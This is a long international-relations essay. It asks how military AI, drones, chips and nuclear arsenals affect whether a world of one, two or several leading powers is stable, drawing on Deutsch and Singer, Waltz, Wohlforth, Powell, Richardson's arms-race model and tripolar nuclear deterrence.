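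Chips are decisive when a state wants to run thousands of agents continuously, for example to search all of an opponent's networks while repairing its own, or to watch every video feed along a border. The newest chips widen the gap between states in this kind of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, attributes the difference to agents' need for fast memory and fast links between chips as well as arithmetic. By Epoch AI's model, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can serve eight times as many agent requests as an H200, the chip that Nvidia was preparing to sell to China in April 2026. These figures are calculated, and in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 achieved about half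 of the predicted performance. Still, shares of raw computing power probably understate how far ahead the United States is in running agents.

A lag also matters more when the frontier moves quickly. AISI treats the months between a closed model and its open equivalent as time for defenders with access to the closed model to find and fix their own flaws. A state without access is exposed during those months, because others can find flaws in its networks that it cannot find first.

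### Who gets the restricted models

Developers now decide who may use their strongest cyber capabilities. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI limits the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. Anthropic also restricts access to Claude Mythos. Ordinary customers get a weaker version or no access.

The US government is best placed to obtain frontier AI. Gupta reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to put frontier AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them. It had tried to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk. Anthropic could challenge the designation in American courts, but a foreign defense ministry that lost access would have no such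 recourse. This is Gupta's main worry, along with quieter measures such as slowing a service down during a war.

Britain has had narrower access. AISI tested both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so British officials know what these models can do and can warn their own defenders, but permission to test a model does not include permission to use it in military operations. There is little public evidence about most other governments' access, and the lack of an announcement does not prove that a government was refused. A government without access must either persuade an American company to grant it or use an open model that is some months older.

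Open models largely escape restrictions on access. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of them, and the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk reportedly cover certain closed models but no open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restricting the best models therefore preserves a lead of some months for governments with access, but it cannot stop other governments from advancing.

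### Armed drones and autonomous ones

Weapons have spread much further than computing power. Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to a 2020 count by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann in *Foreign Affairs*. Another 18 states obtained them between 2011 and 2019, bringing the total to 21. The total is now much higher. The Turkish firm Baykar alone says it has export contracts with more than 30 countries.

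At least five states both make and export armed drones: the United States, Israel, China, Turkey and Iran. Turkey has taken the lead in exports. In a dataset that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, released in September 2024, Turkey accounts for about 65% of armed drone sales since 2018, China for 26% and the United States for 8%. A mid-sized power has thus outsold both leading powers in a class of weapon, which is hard to imagine happening with fighter jets or AI chips.

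These counts include only large drones that fly from runways, not the small ones that soldiers build from commercial parts. Nearly any army can have armed drones, because a unit can make one by strapping a grenade to a hobby drone.

Most of these drones are not autonomous. A crew flies a typical armed drone by radio and decides when to fire. Some drones also have terminal guidance, which means a person picks the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch, so jamming the radio link no longer saves the target. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that such software raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20% to around 70–80%. It also reports that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when its factories made close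 to two million drones of all kinds. The AI-enhanced drones were equal to only about half of one percent of that output, even though Ukraine's army arguably needed them more than any other.

A weapon can choose its own target without AI in the modern sense. Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at any radar that is transmitting. Israel sold it to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among others. Simple autonomy therefore spread long ago, but software that can tell a tank from a tractor under jamming is still rare in the field. Counting drone owners overstates the spread of AI and mainly shows that many states have drones on which such software could be installed.

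### Battlefield data

States that have fought recently hold combat data that richer states lack. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. Engineers can use such video to train a model to recognize camouflaged vehicles from above in winter. A peacetime exercise would not produce as much of this footage.

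No public source compares countries' collections of combat data, so any ranking is guesswork. Wars produce this data, which gives Ukraine and Russia an advantage over France or Japan. Cai and Zhang point out that data is local, which limits how far footage from the Donbas would help an army in the Himalayas. Footage also loses value as opponents change their equipment and jamming. Countries can still trade it, however. In January 2026 Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that allies would be able to train their own models on Ukrainian combat data. Both sides have a reason to make such deals, since Ukraine's partners have the chips to use its recordings.

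### Who can use what they buy

A state may own military AI and still fight as it did before. Horowitz explained why in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory holds that a state's ability to use a military innovation depends on how much money and organizational change the innovation requires. The money required depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organizational change required depends on how far a force must alter its recruitment, training and doctrine. Forces find this change easier if they spend on experiments and define their mission broadly, and harder if they are old, because people who rose under the existing system have more to lose.

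Horowitz's theory predicts that expensive innovations that fit existing habits will favor rich states, and that cheap but disruptive ones will favor young, flexible organizations and can change the ranking of powers. Horowitz gives the example of suicide bombing, which newer militant groups adopted while older ones such as the Provisional IRA did not. When an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, as the aircraft carrier was, the first to master it can keep the advantage for decades.

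Small drones fall into the cheap and disruptive group, and Ukraine is a good test of Horowitz's theory. Ukraine let volunteers and frontline units experiment, set up a government office called Brave1 in 2023 to bring inventors and soldiers together, and made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a flexible organization. If money alone decided the drone competition, Ukraine should have lost, because its economy was far smaller than Russia's.

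Russia's response fits the theory less well. Its armed forces were older, larger and more rigid, yet in 2024 they created a specialist drone center, Rubicon, and have copied many Ukrainian methods. Losing soldiers every day seems to push even a rigid army to change, so peacetime signs of flexibility may be a poor guide to how long an advantage lasts in war. Organization could not remove every limit on Ukraine's success. Gupta recounts that in 2022 Ukraine's explosive sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian warships near Crimea and washed ashore because Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate service there.

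Leading states also struggle to adopt military AI. For *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior American national security figures, who often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. The interviewers work for OpenAI, which gains if armed forces adopt AI faster, but Danzig's point counts against the company's product as much as for it. America has millions of chips, but its lead in fighting power does not yet match its lead in chips.

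Advanced chips, computing power and frontier models are highly concentrated, and access to the most dangerous cyber capabilities is narrower still. Armed drones and published model weights have spread widely, though the best published weights come from a few Chinese companies. States acquire battlefield data and capable organizations mostly by fighting or by painful reform, and wealth helps less. Cai and Zhang's term "quasi-multipolar" describes the spread of drones fairly well. In computing power, the United States has about seven times China's share, so even "bipolar" overstates how evenly it is divided.

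## Whether two, several or one leading power makes for peace

Scholars of international relations have argued since the early 1960s over whether war is least likely with several great powers, two, or one. Anyone who calls a quasi-multipolar order safe or dangerous is using one of their arguments, though these scholars were not thinking about AI.

*Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (Deutsch and Singer, 1964) makes the classic case for several powers, but it uses "stability" more broadly than strategic stability. In passages reproduced in *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008), a reader's notes on the article, a system is stable if it will probably keep its essential characteristics, with no state dominant, most members surviving and no large-scale war. A system that is stable in this sense can still give two of its members strong reasons to strike first in a crisis.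 The definition also excludes a peaceful world under one dominant state, so it cannot be used to compare systems with one, two and several leading powers. The amount of war is a fairer standard, provided that wars between great powers are counted separately from wars against weaker states.

### The case for several powers

Deutsch and Singer expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moved from two great powers toward several. Their argument runs as follows:

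1. A system of n states contains n(n - 1)/2 pairs, so relationships multiply much faster than states do.
2. With many relationships, an enemy on one issue is often an ally on another, which keeps quarrels from hardening into permanent hostility.
3. A government has limited attention. Each additional power draws some of it away from existing rivals, and a rivalry needs a minimum of attention before it leads to armed conflict.

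Cross-cutting quarrels can keep states from treating each other as simply enemies. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) points out that in the 1970s Saudi Arabia and the United States disagreed about Israel but both wanted to block radical socialism in the Arab world. States between two camps can also mediate, or at least provide a venue, as France did in 1968 when it offered Paris for talks between the United States and North Vietnam. But outsiders can exploit cross-cutting quarrels. Soviet communism had little appeal in the Arab world, but Moscow won friends there by arming militant states against Israel. A state that is losing on one issue has a reason to inflame another if that will split its opponents.

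Each added power also creates new pairs of states that could go to war, so more powers are safer only if the risk per pair falls faster than the number of pairs rises. Whether it does depends on how hostile attention leads to war. Suppose each of n states divides its attention equally among its rivals, and set the total risk of war in a two-power system at 1. The risk for each pair is then 1/(n - 1) if one side's hostile attention is enough to start a war, and 1/(n - 1)² if a war takes sustained hostility from both sides.

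| Great powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk if one side is enough | Total risk if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but under the same premise about attention, eight powers are four times as dangerous as two in one column and a little over half as dangerous in the other. Deutsch and Singer's conclusion therefore fits wars that grow out of long mutual rivalries much better than it fits a sudden attack by one determined state.

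Deutsch and Singer also attached two conditions that later users of their argument tend to drop. In a footnote, they set aside any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, and Cai and Zhang think AI is bringing such a change. Deutsch and Singer also did not expect multipolar systems to last, because they found that in the long run even these destroy themselves as states absorb one another. They cite the historian Arnold Toynbee's count of Italian city-states, which fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They thought tight bipolar systems were much less stable, and hoped that a slower spread of nuclear weapons would let a more multipolar world give people time to find something better.

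### The case for two

Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in the same year, in the journal *Daedalus*. He thought that two great powers know exactly where the danger lies. Each watches the other closely and reacts to every move, so neither can gain a position from which it might win. Each can also provide for its own security by building up its own forces, so it depends little on its allies and can refuse to follow them into a war. When Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, the United States forced them to withdraw, and the alliance survived.

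Deutsch and Singer thought that divided attention cools rivalries, while Waltz thought that it causes mistakes. Waltz restated the point decades later in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*. In a multipolar system, a state relies on allies as well as its own efforts, uncertainty about who is stronger grows with the number of states, and the strength and cohesion of a coalition are hard to estimate. The number of possible line-ups grows much faster than the number of pairs of states. Two powers can line up against each other in only one way. If some may stay out, three can do so in six ways, five in 90 and eight in 3,025. A planner has to guess which few of these are plausible.

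AI probably strengthens this part of Waltz's case, because a state cannot count a rival's software the way it counts missiles. A state with seven rivals has to judge the software of each one, and that of its allies, which is equally hard to assess, so it accumulates more errors than a state with a single rival.

The characteristic error of bipolarity is overreaction. With only two powers, any gain for one looks like a loss for the other, and even remote places matter. Waltz accepted this in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), but called overreaction the lesser evil because it leads only to spending and limited wars. The limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, so the case for bipolarity depends heavily on counting only wars between the great powers.

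According to the summary in Haas's *International Subsystems* (1970), the political scientist Richard Rosecrance thought that a bipolar world has many crises and powers willing to go to the brink of war, while a multipolar one has fewer arms races but more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. Rosecrance recommended a "bi-multipolar" arrangement to combine the advantages of both, which resembles the later order that Cai and Zhang describe. Wayman objected that the term confuses how power is distributed with who sides with whom. The same objection applies to "quasi-multipolar", since it covers both what a mid-sized state can build and whether it acts independently of the leaders.

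### Allies that drag and allies that wait

In 1990, Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder made Waltz's point about allies more precise in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. They noticed that multipolarity seems to produce two opposite mistakes. In a chain gang, states tie themselves so closely to an ally that it can drag all of them into its war. In buck-passing, each state leaves the others to stop an aggressor until it is nearly too late. A theory based only on the number of powers can't predict which mistake states will make.

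Germany's position in 1914 shows how a chain gang forms. According to Wayman, Germany felt surrounded and had only one ally among the European great powers, Austria-Hungary. It could not risk losing that ally, so it promised unconditional support in the quarrel with Serbia. Austria-Hungary then made demands that Serbia could not fully accept, rejected the conciliatory reply and prepared to invade. Russia mobilized, Germany activated its war plan against France, and most of Europe was at war. In the 1930s Germany was again the danger, but Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that somebody else would contain it.

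Christensen and Snyder explain the difference by what leaders believed about the technology of war. In 1914 they thought the attacker would win quickly, so they felt they had to join at once or risk seeing an ally defeated within weeks. In the 1930s, Britain and France remembered the trenches, expected defense to hold, and thought they could safely wait while others fought. On this account, leaders who come to believe that AI gives the attacker a decisive early advantage will stick closely to their allies, including the reckless ones. If they decide that cheap drones favor the defender, they may leave a victim to fight alone. These beliefs affect leaders' decisions even when they are mistaken, as the generals' belief in the offensive was in 1914.

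In Waltz's account, a bipolar world is manageable because the two leading states can avoid being drawn into allies' wars when they can do without those allies. The spread of AI complicates this argument. Washington could overrule Britain and France in the 1956 Suez crisis because it did not need them to defend itself, but its AI industry needs Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory chips. An American president might have to treat a threat to South Korea's factories as a threat to America's own military strength, which would make it harder to stay out of a Korean dispute. Two states can therefore lead the world by a wide margin and still lack the independence from allies that Waltz's argument requires.

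### The case for one

Until the 1990s, most participants in the debate assumed that no state could dominate the system for long. William Wohlforth, who later argued for "partial unipolarity" with Stephen Brooks, challenged this in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). He reasoned that great powers have fought many of their worst wars over who should lead, and that this contest disappears when one state is too far ahead for any other to catch up. Second-rank states also have less to fear from one another, because they all know the leader can decide any regional quarrel. He thought the arrangement would last because the United States led in every kind of power and was protected by two oceans, while any challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its own neighbors first.

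A. F. K. Organski made an earlier version of this argument when he claimed that preponderance brings peace. A much stronger state gets what it wants without fighting because a much weaker one would be foolish to resist. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, pointed out that this assumes the stronger state's demands stay fixed. As one state grows stronger, the other becomes more willing to accept any particular demand, but the stronger one also demands more. It is unclear in advance which effect is larger.

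Powell built a model in which two states bargain over territory and either may attack. If each knows how much the other would gain and lose by fighting, they always reach a settlement, because a war would waste resources that they could divide. War becomes possible when each is unsure how willing the other is to fight. Even then, neither attacks if the territory is already divided roughly as a war would divide it. Suppose a state has an 80% chance of winning all the territory, and its losses from fighting would equal 10% of the territory's value. It can then expect a war to leave it with the equivalent of 70%, so it has reason to attack if it holds 50% but not if it already holds 80%. An even balance of power is no safer in itself. With the same losses, a state that holds 20% and has an even chance of winning can expect the equivalent of 40% from a war, so it also has reason to attack.

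In Powell's model, peace depends on how closely the distribution of power matches the existing division of benefits. This is useful when military technology spreads quickly, because cheap drones and borrowed software can change a state's chance of winning within a few years, while borders stay where an earlier war left them. Azerbaijan's attack on Armenian forces in 2020 fits this pattern. The front line dated from a war that Azerbaijan had lost in 1994, and Azerbaijan had since become much richer and better armed. The model keeps states' relative power fixed while they bargain and assumes that a war ends in total victory. It also covers only two states, so it doesn't show how a third power would change the result.

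In *Unrest Assured* (2011), Nuno Monteiro accepted Wohlforth's claim about great powers but denied that it makes unipolarity peaceful. War between great powers is impossible by definition when there is only one, but the leader can still fight weaker states, and weaker states can fight one another. During the Cold War, a small state at odds with one superpower could seek protection from the other, but under unipolarity it has no such sponsor. It may decide that it needs nuclear weapons or other means of protecting itself. The leader sees these efforts as a threat, and neither side can convincingly promise restraint. If the leader withdraws to avoid such conflicts, regional rivals may fight one another because its presence no longer restrains them.

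Monteiro calculates that great powers spent 59% of years at war under unipolarity, compared with 18% under multipolarity and 16% under bipolarity. The unipolar figure covers only the United States, which was at war for 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The other two figures average over several states, so the comparison is imperfect. Two long occupations also account for most of the unipolar figure, and a different president in 2003 might have changed it a great deal. Still, the United States did fight these wars, and its opponents had no great-power protector, as Monteiro's theory predicts.

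Wohlforth and Monteiro can both be right, because one dominant power may prevent the rare war that kills tens of millions while making smaller wars more common. A government in Seoul or Tehran would weigh those outcomes differently from one in Washington.

### An arms race with n runners

The disagreement over attention can be made exact for arms races. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, described each state's arms as growing in response to its rivals and shrinking under the burden of paying for them. For n identical states, the equation for state i is:

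dx_i/dt = k(sum of the others' arms) - a x_i + g

Here x_i is the state's stock of arms and k is how strongly it reacts to each unit that a rival holds. The burden of its own arms is a, and g is a constant grievance that would make it arm even if nobody else did. Subtracting one state's equation from another's shows that any difference between their arsenals shrinks at the rate a + k. The states therefore end up alike, and a single equation describes them all:

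dx/dt = [k(n - 1) - a]x + g

If a is larger than k(n - 1), each state's arms settle at g/[a - k(n - 1)]. If a is smaller, they grow without limit. With k = 0.2, a = 0.5 and g = 1, two states settle at 3.3 units each and three settle at 10 each. With four states, k(n - 1) is 0.6, so the burden no longer holds the reaction back and the race never settles. Adding the fourth state causes this without any state becoming more hostile, since k and g are the same throughout.

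Suppose that each state divides its attention among its rivals, so that each rival provokes a reaction of only k/(n - 1). The factor n - 1 cancels, the condition becomes a > k, and every state settles at 3.3 units however many states there are. Deutsch and Singer are right about arms races if states react this way, but not if each rival provokes the full reaction. Actual reactions are probably somewhere between these two cases. If the reaction to each rival falls only with the square root of the number of rivals, seven states still settle, at 99 units each, but with eight states the arms race no longer settles.

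Which version applies depends partly on what a state fears. A state that expects to fight its rivals one at a time needs to match only the strongest, so if its rivals are equally strong, it does not matter how many there are. But a state that fears a coalition must match its rivals' combined arms, so each new rival adds to the arms it needs. Alliances also change the result. If four states form two pairs, and allies do not arm against each other, each state faces two rivals instead of three and the race settles at 10 units, the same level as for three states that are all rivals. A state facing the uncertainty about coalitions that Waltz describes has reason to prepare for the worst line-up.

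AI could also make attention less scarce, though nobody has measured this effect. Deutsch and Singer had in mind ministers and staffs who can follow only so many quarrels at once. A state whose software monitors every rival's deployments and flags each change may react to all of them as fully as it once reacted to one. Money would still limit these reactions, but the case for several powers relies on limited attention, and that limit would be weaker.

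The equation describes only arms-race stability. It does not cover whether the weapons being built encourage a first strike, and, as Schelling's missile example showed, two growing arsenals can make a first strike harder. It also assumes that governments react mechanically, so it leaves out the possibility that one notices where the race is heading and proposes a treaty.

### What the historical tests found

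According to *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Lee Ray and Bentley 2010), Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey expected the amount of war that major powers fought to depend on how military and industrial capabilities were divided among them. Their 1972 study tested this for the years 1820 to 1965, with readings about every five years. They summarized the division of capabilities with an index called CON, which is zero when all the powers are equal and one when a single power holds everything. They then compared each reading with the amount of war in the following years, measured in nation-months, the total months that all states spent at war.

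An even distribution of power was associated with less war in the nineteenth century, but preponderance was in the twentieth. Later studies disagreed. Powell lists some that favor an even distribution (Siverson and Tennefoss), some that favor preponderance (Kim, and separately Moul), and some that found no significant relationship (Maoz, and Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman). Edward Mansfield found war least likely when power was either very evenly or very unevenly distributed. If Powell's own model is right, mixed results are to be expected, because none of these measures of power reflects how satisfied states were with what they already held.

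CON is also a poor measure of the number of poles. In a system of five powers, CON is 0.61 if two states each hold half of all capabilities and the other three hold none. It is also 0.61 if one state holds 69% and the other four hold just under 8% each. Most people would call the first system bipolar and the second unipolar, so a correlation between CON and war can't show whether Waltz or Wohlforth is right.

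Haas studied a wider sample of regional systems from European, Asian and Hawaiian history. He collected 33 measures of how each system was stratified, took measures of war from two older datasets, and used factor analysis, which groups variables that rise and fall together. Multipolarity, a large number of members and frequent war fell into the same group. Haas concluded, in a passage Wayman quotes, that "bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars". Haas acknowledged that the sample was small, and Wayman complains that he sorted whole eras into "bipolar" and "multipolar" by impression, without saying whether he meant the distribution of power or the pattern of alliances. Since multipolar systems also tended to have more members, some of the extra wars may have occurred simply because there were more states to fight them.

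Bruce Bueno de Mesquita came closest to testing the count of pairs directly, and he found that more pairs went with more war in the twentieth century, the reverse of what Deutsch and Singer predicted. He grouped all states into clusters according to their alliances, counted the pairs of clusters with the formula n(n - 1)/2, and compared that number with the amount of war in the next five years. The correlation with war was 0.32 for the number of pairs and 0.52 for the increase in that number over the previous five years. Squaring the correlations shows that the number of pairs accounts for about 10% of the variation in war, and the increase for about 27%.

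Wayman doubted the method because it treats every cluster alike. In 1960 Finland and Mongolia formed a cluster of their own. With ten other clusters already counted, adding this one raised the number of pairs from 45 to 55, as adding NATO would have, but the Finland-Mongolia cluster probably did not affect the chance of a great-power war. The same caution applies to inferring a level of danger from the number of pairs among today's mid-sized holders of military AI.

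### Power and alliances separated

Wayman thought that Waltz was partly addressing a different question from Deutsch and Singer. Waltz favored a world in which two states held most of the power, while Deutsch and Singer favored one in which states had friends in several camps. A system can have both features or neither, as Europe's history since 1919 shows.

| | Alliances spread out | Alliances in two blocs |
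|---|---|---|
| **Power shared by several states** | Between the First World War and Hitler's rise | Second World War |
| **Power held mainly by two** | Early 1970s | Early 1950s |

He tested the two dimensions on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, which numbered between four and eight at any time. He wrote up the theory and circulated it before he looked at the data, to avoid fitting it to the results. For power, he called a system bipolar if the two strongest states held more than half of all major-power capabilities. For alliances, he counted each set of powers that all had defense pacts with one another as a single pole, and divided the number of poles by the number of powers. If three of five powers formed one bloc and the other two stood alone, there would be three poles and a score of 0.6. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01.

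Power was multipolar in 34% of the years, and 27% of the major powers' wars began in those years, so wars were if anything slightly less frequent under multipolar power. But they were much bigger, with three-quarters of high magnitude, including both world wars. Three-quarters of the wars that began under bipolar power were of low magnitude. The relationship weakens if the cutoffs change, but its direction stays the same.

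Alliances had the opposite effect in the twentieth century. When they became less clustered, less war followed, with a correlation of -0.56 between the changes. In the nineteenth century, looser alliances were followed by more war. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in that era may have led states to leave their blocs to keep their options open, and may also have led to war, but he had no measure of hostility to test this.

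From this Wayman recommended, for his own time, keeping power concentrated in two states and alliances loose. That is close to a quasi-multipolar order in which India or the UAE deals with both Washington and Beijing. But he also advised against large transfers of weapons technology because they could undermine the bipolar distribution of power, and several of the states that Cai and Zhang describe got their military AI through such transfers. The UAE's imported drones may have made it less dependent on either camp, and Wayman's evidence from the twentieth century favors that independence. If enough states did the same and went on to build serious forces, however, power would no longer be concentrated in two states, as he recommended. His cutoff also can't show that two powers are better than one, because it would classify a system in which a single state held 51% of capabilities as bipolar.

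### Why the record cannot settle it

Wars between great powers are too rare for reliable statistics. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average over the past five centuries at one per decade, with only three in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War. Wayman's readings at five-year intervals yield about 30 observations, roughly a dozen of them from the twentieth century. The two world wars dominate any measure of magnitude, and without them the finding that multipolar power brings bigger wars would lose its most important support. Wayman calls the analysis preliminary, and no correlation he found explains even half of the variation in war.

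Scholars also disagree about how to code polarity. Wayman's measure makes the 1950s the decade of greatest alliance bipolarity since the Napoleonic Wars. Bueno de Mesquita's puts them among the four decades of greatest alliance multipolarity, because his count rises whenever new countries become independent. When Wayman compared eight published measures with his own, some that were meant to measure the same thing were negatively correlated. Many writers treat the war between Athens and Sparta as the textbook bipolar war, but Wayman uses it as an example of multipolar power because, he argues, neither city could do without the navy or the wealth of its allies.

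The claim that the great powers have been at peace with each other since 1945 depends on how China is classified. American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. If China is counted as a great power by then, the bipolar era had a great-power war in its first decade.

Chance is a poor explanation for the long peace. If great-power wars still began at random at the old average rate of one a decade, the probability of 80 years without one would be about 1 in 3,000. The rate had been falling for centuries, which makes the gap less surprising, but something probably changed. Nuclear weapons and bipolarity arrived at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949, just as the two were becoming the only superpowers. Waltz's case for bipolarity in the Cold War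 already relied on both sides' second-strike capability, which depends more on their weapons than on the number of powers.

The peace has also outlasted the Soviet Union by more than thirty years. This favors the nuclear explanation over the bipolar one, although Wohlforth could credit American dominance for the peace since the Soviet collapse. A proper test would need a bipolar system without nuclear weapons, or a system of several roughly equal great powers that all have them, and modern history has produced neither.

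## Deterrence among three or more armed states

Most of the historical evidence on polarity predates nuclear weapons, which may change how the number of powers affects stability. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (*World Politics*, 1966) described a conflict between balance-of-power theorists, who held that a system with several powers is more stable than one with two, other things being equal, and arms-control theorists, who held that every additional independent nuclear power directly threatens stability. Both can be right, because a third power could ally with a threatened state but also adds a second arsenal that might destroy that state's forces. Five states had tested nuclear weapons by 1966, and nine have them today.

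### Nine arsenals and no treaty

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, gives the best public estimates.

| State | Warheads in the military stockpile, January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | about 4,400 |
| United States | about 3,700 |
| China | about 620 |
| France | about 290 |
| United Kingdom | secret, with a ceiling of 260 |
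| India | about 190 |
| Pakistan | about 170 |
| Israel | about 90 |
| North Korea | about 60 |

The American figure follows from the estimate that Russia and the United States together hold 83% of the world's 9,745 warheads. They also own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads on high alert.

China had roughly 200 warheads in 2020. The US government expects about 1,000 by 2030 and possibly 1,500 by 2035, according to the Atlantic Council. These projections cover China's whole stockpile, but commentators often compare them with New START's limit of 1,550 warheads each for Russia and the United States, which counted only deployed strategic warheads. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) points out that 1,000 Chinese warheads would equal only about a quarter of the Russian or American stockpile.

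New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, and in September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for one more year. In January, Donald Trump said, "If it expires, it expires" (Quincy Institute). Russia and the United States now have no legally binding limits on their nuclear forces (Woolf 2026, *Four options for arms control after New START*). CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that they had agreed to keep talking, but in June SIPRI still found no successor agreement.

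CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* argues that the treaty's end does not mean an arms race is starting. That is fair, since a government allowed to build more warheads may choose not to. But the United States and Russia stopped officially declaring their deployed forces when the treaty ended, so their planners and outside analysts have less information to check their fears against.

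### Why three states cannot all have parity

Two rivals can both have parity if they hold equal numbers. Suppose instead that each of three states, A, B and C, insists on at least as many warheads as the other two combined:

A ≥ B + C
B ≥ A + C
C ≥ A + B

Suppose three states with arsenals A, B and C each want to match the other two combined, so that A ≥ B + C, B ≥ A + C and C ≥ A + B. Adding these inequalities gives A + B + C ≥ 2(A + B + C), which is true only if all three states have no weapons. Even if only the first two states follow this rule, their inequalities add up to 0 ≥ 2C, so the third state must have no weapons. If all three start with 1,550 weapons and keep building to match the other two, their arsenals double each round, to 3,100 and then 6,200. The rule lacks the term in Richardson's arms-race equation that slows growth to reflect the burden of arms.

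All three states can meet their requirements if each demands less. If each wants only a fraction r of the other two's combined total, the same addition shows that r can't exceed one-half, so each must settle for equality with its rivals individually. With four states, the limit falls to one-third.

Andrew Krepinevich of the Hudson Institute made the pessimistic case in *The New Nuclear Age* (2022). He reasoned that if China reached 1,550 warheads, American planners might want another 1,550 to match Russia and China together, Russian planners would want the same, and China would not give up its new status. He expected an arms race in which all three keep pursuing parity without reaching it.

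Amy Nelson and Michael O'Hanlon describe the same deadlock as a bargaining problem in Brookings' *The limits of nuclear arithmetic in a tripolar age* (2026). They write that the United States cannot accept limits that let Russia and China each match it, and that Russia and China would reject limits that keep their combined total below that of the United States, Britain and France. A treaty that allowed the United States 3,000 warheads and Russia and China 1,800 each could satisfy both demands as worded. But Russia would be accepting three-fifths of the American level after insisting on equality for half a century, and the United States would have 600 fewer warheads than Russia and China combined, which would not satisfy Americans who want to match both at once.

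Lowther and Cimbala, in *Nuclear Strategic Parity in a Tripolar World* (2026), are among those Americans. They object that analysts treat Russia and China as separate threats, as if the United States could turn the same arsenal from one to the other. They fear that a president facing two nuclear peers would be deterred instead of deterring them. On SIPRI's figures, the United States would need about 1,300 more warheads to match both today. Lowther and Cimbala cite an official estimate that the force already planned will cost $817 billion over ten years, and say that no credible estimate exists for a larger force.

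The proposal that the United States match the combined arsenals of Russia and China has a weakness besides its cost. If Russia responds by restoring equality with the United States, the United States will again fall short by the size of China's arsenal, however much it has built.

### Enough to retaliate

The problem disappears if each state wants only a second-strike capability. In 1964 Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, put the requirement at 400 surviving weapons, enough to destroy a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Krepinevich assumes that an American force of 1,550 weapons would have 400 left after a surprise attack. With two rivals, the United States would need 800 surviving weapons, because it might use 400 against one and must still deter the other. He concludes that it would arguably need an arsenal twice as large.

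That follows only if the share of weapons that survives an attack stays the same. The arsenal a state needs is the number of weapons it wants to survive divided by that share.

| Share that survives an attack | Arsenal needed against one rival | Arsenal needed against two |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 26% | about 1,550 | about 3,100 |
| 50% | 800 | 1,600 |
| 80% | 500 | 1,000 |

A state that raises its warheads' survival rate from 26% to 50% can cover a second rival with almost no extra warheads. By this calculation, it doesn't need to match any other state's total, so all three states can meet their requirements at the same time. Krepinevich accepts that submarines at sea are very hard to find, but points out that they must eventually return to port. That justifies keeping enough of them at sea at all times, but it is a weak reason to double the arsenal. However, a joint attack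 by both rivals would lower the survival rate, and AI that tracks submarines and mobile missiles might lower it too.

The dispute over how many warheads are needed is largely about what to target. Lowther and Cimbala report that people who would keep the present arsenal are willing to aim less at weapons and more at what an enemy society values, while supporters of parity want to keep aiming at weapons, which is called counterforce targeting. Assigning two warheads to each of China's roughly 350 new silos takes 700 warheads, and each additional silo takes two more. Counterforce targeting therefore ties the number of warheads a state needs to the size of its rivals' arsenals, a link that a retaliatory force avoids.

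### How Moscow and Beijing see the triangle

Russian analysts have studied the relationship among Russia, China and the United States for years. Luchina (2025), in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, uses Lowell Dittmer's four types of triangle: all three states are hostile to one another, all three cooperate, one is on good terms with two that are enemies, or two cooperate against the third. Luchina thinks Russia and China today fit the last type, which Dittmer called a "stable marriage". Russia has helped China build a missile warning system, and Luchina considers arms control between the two countries unnecessary.

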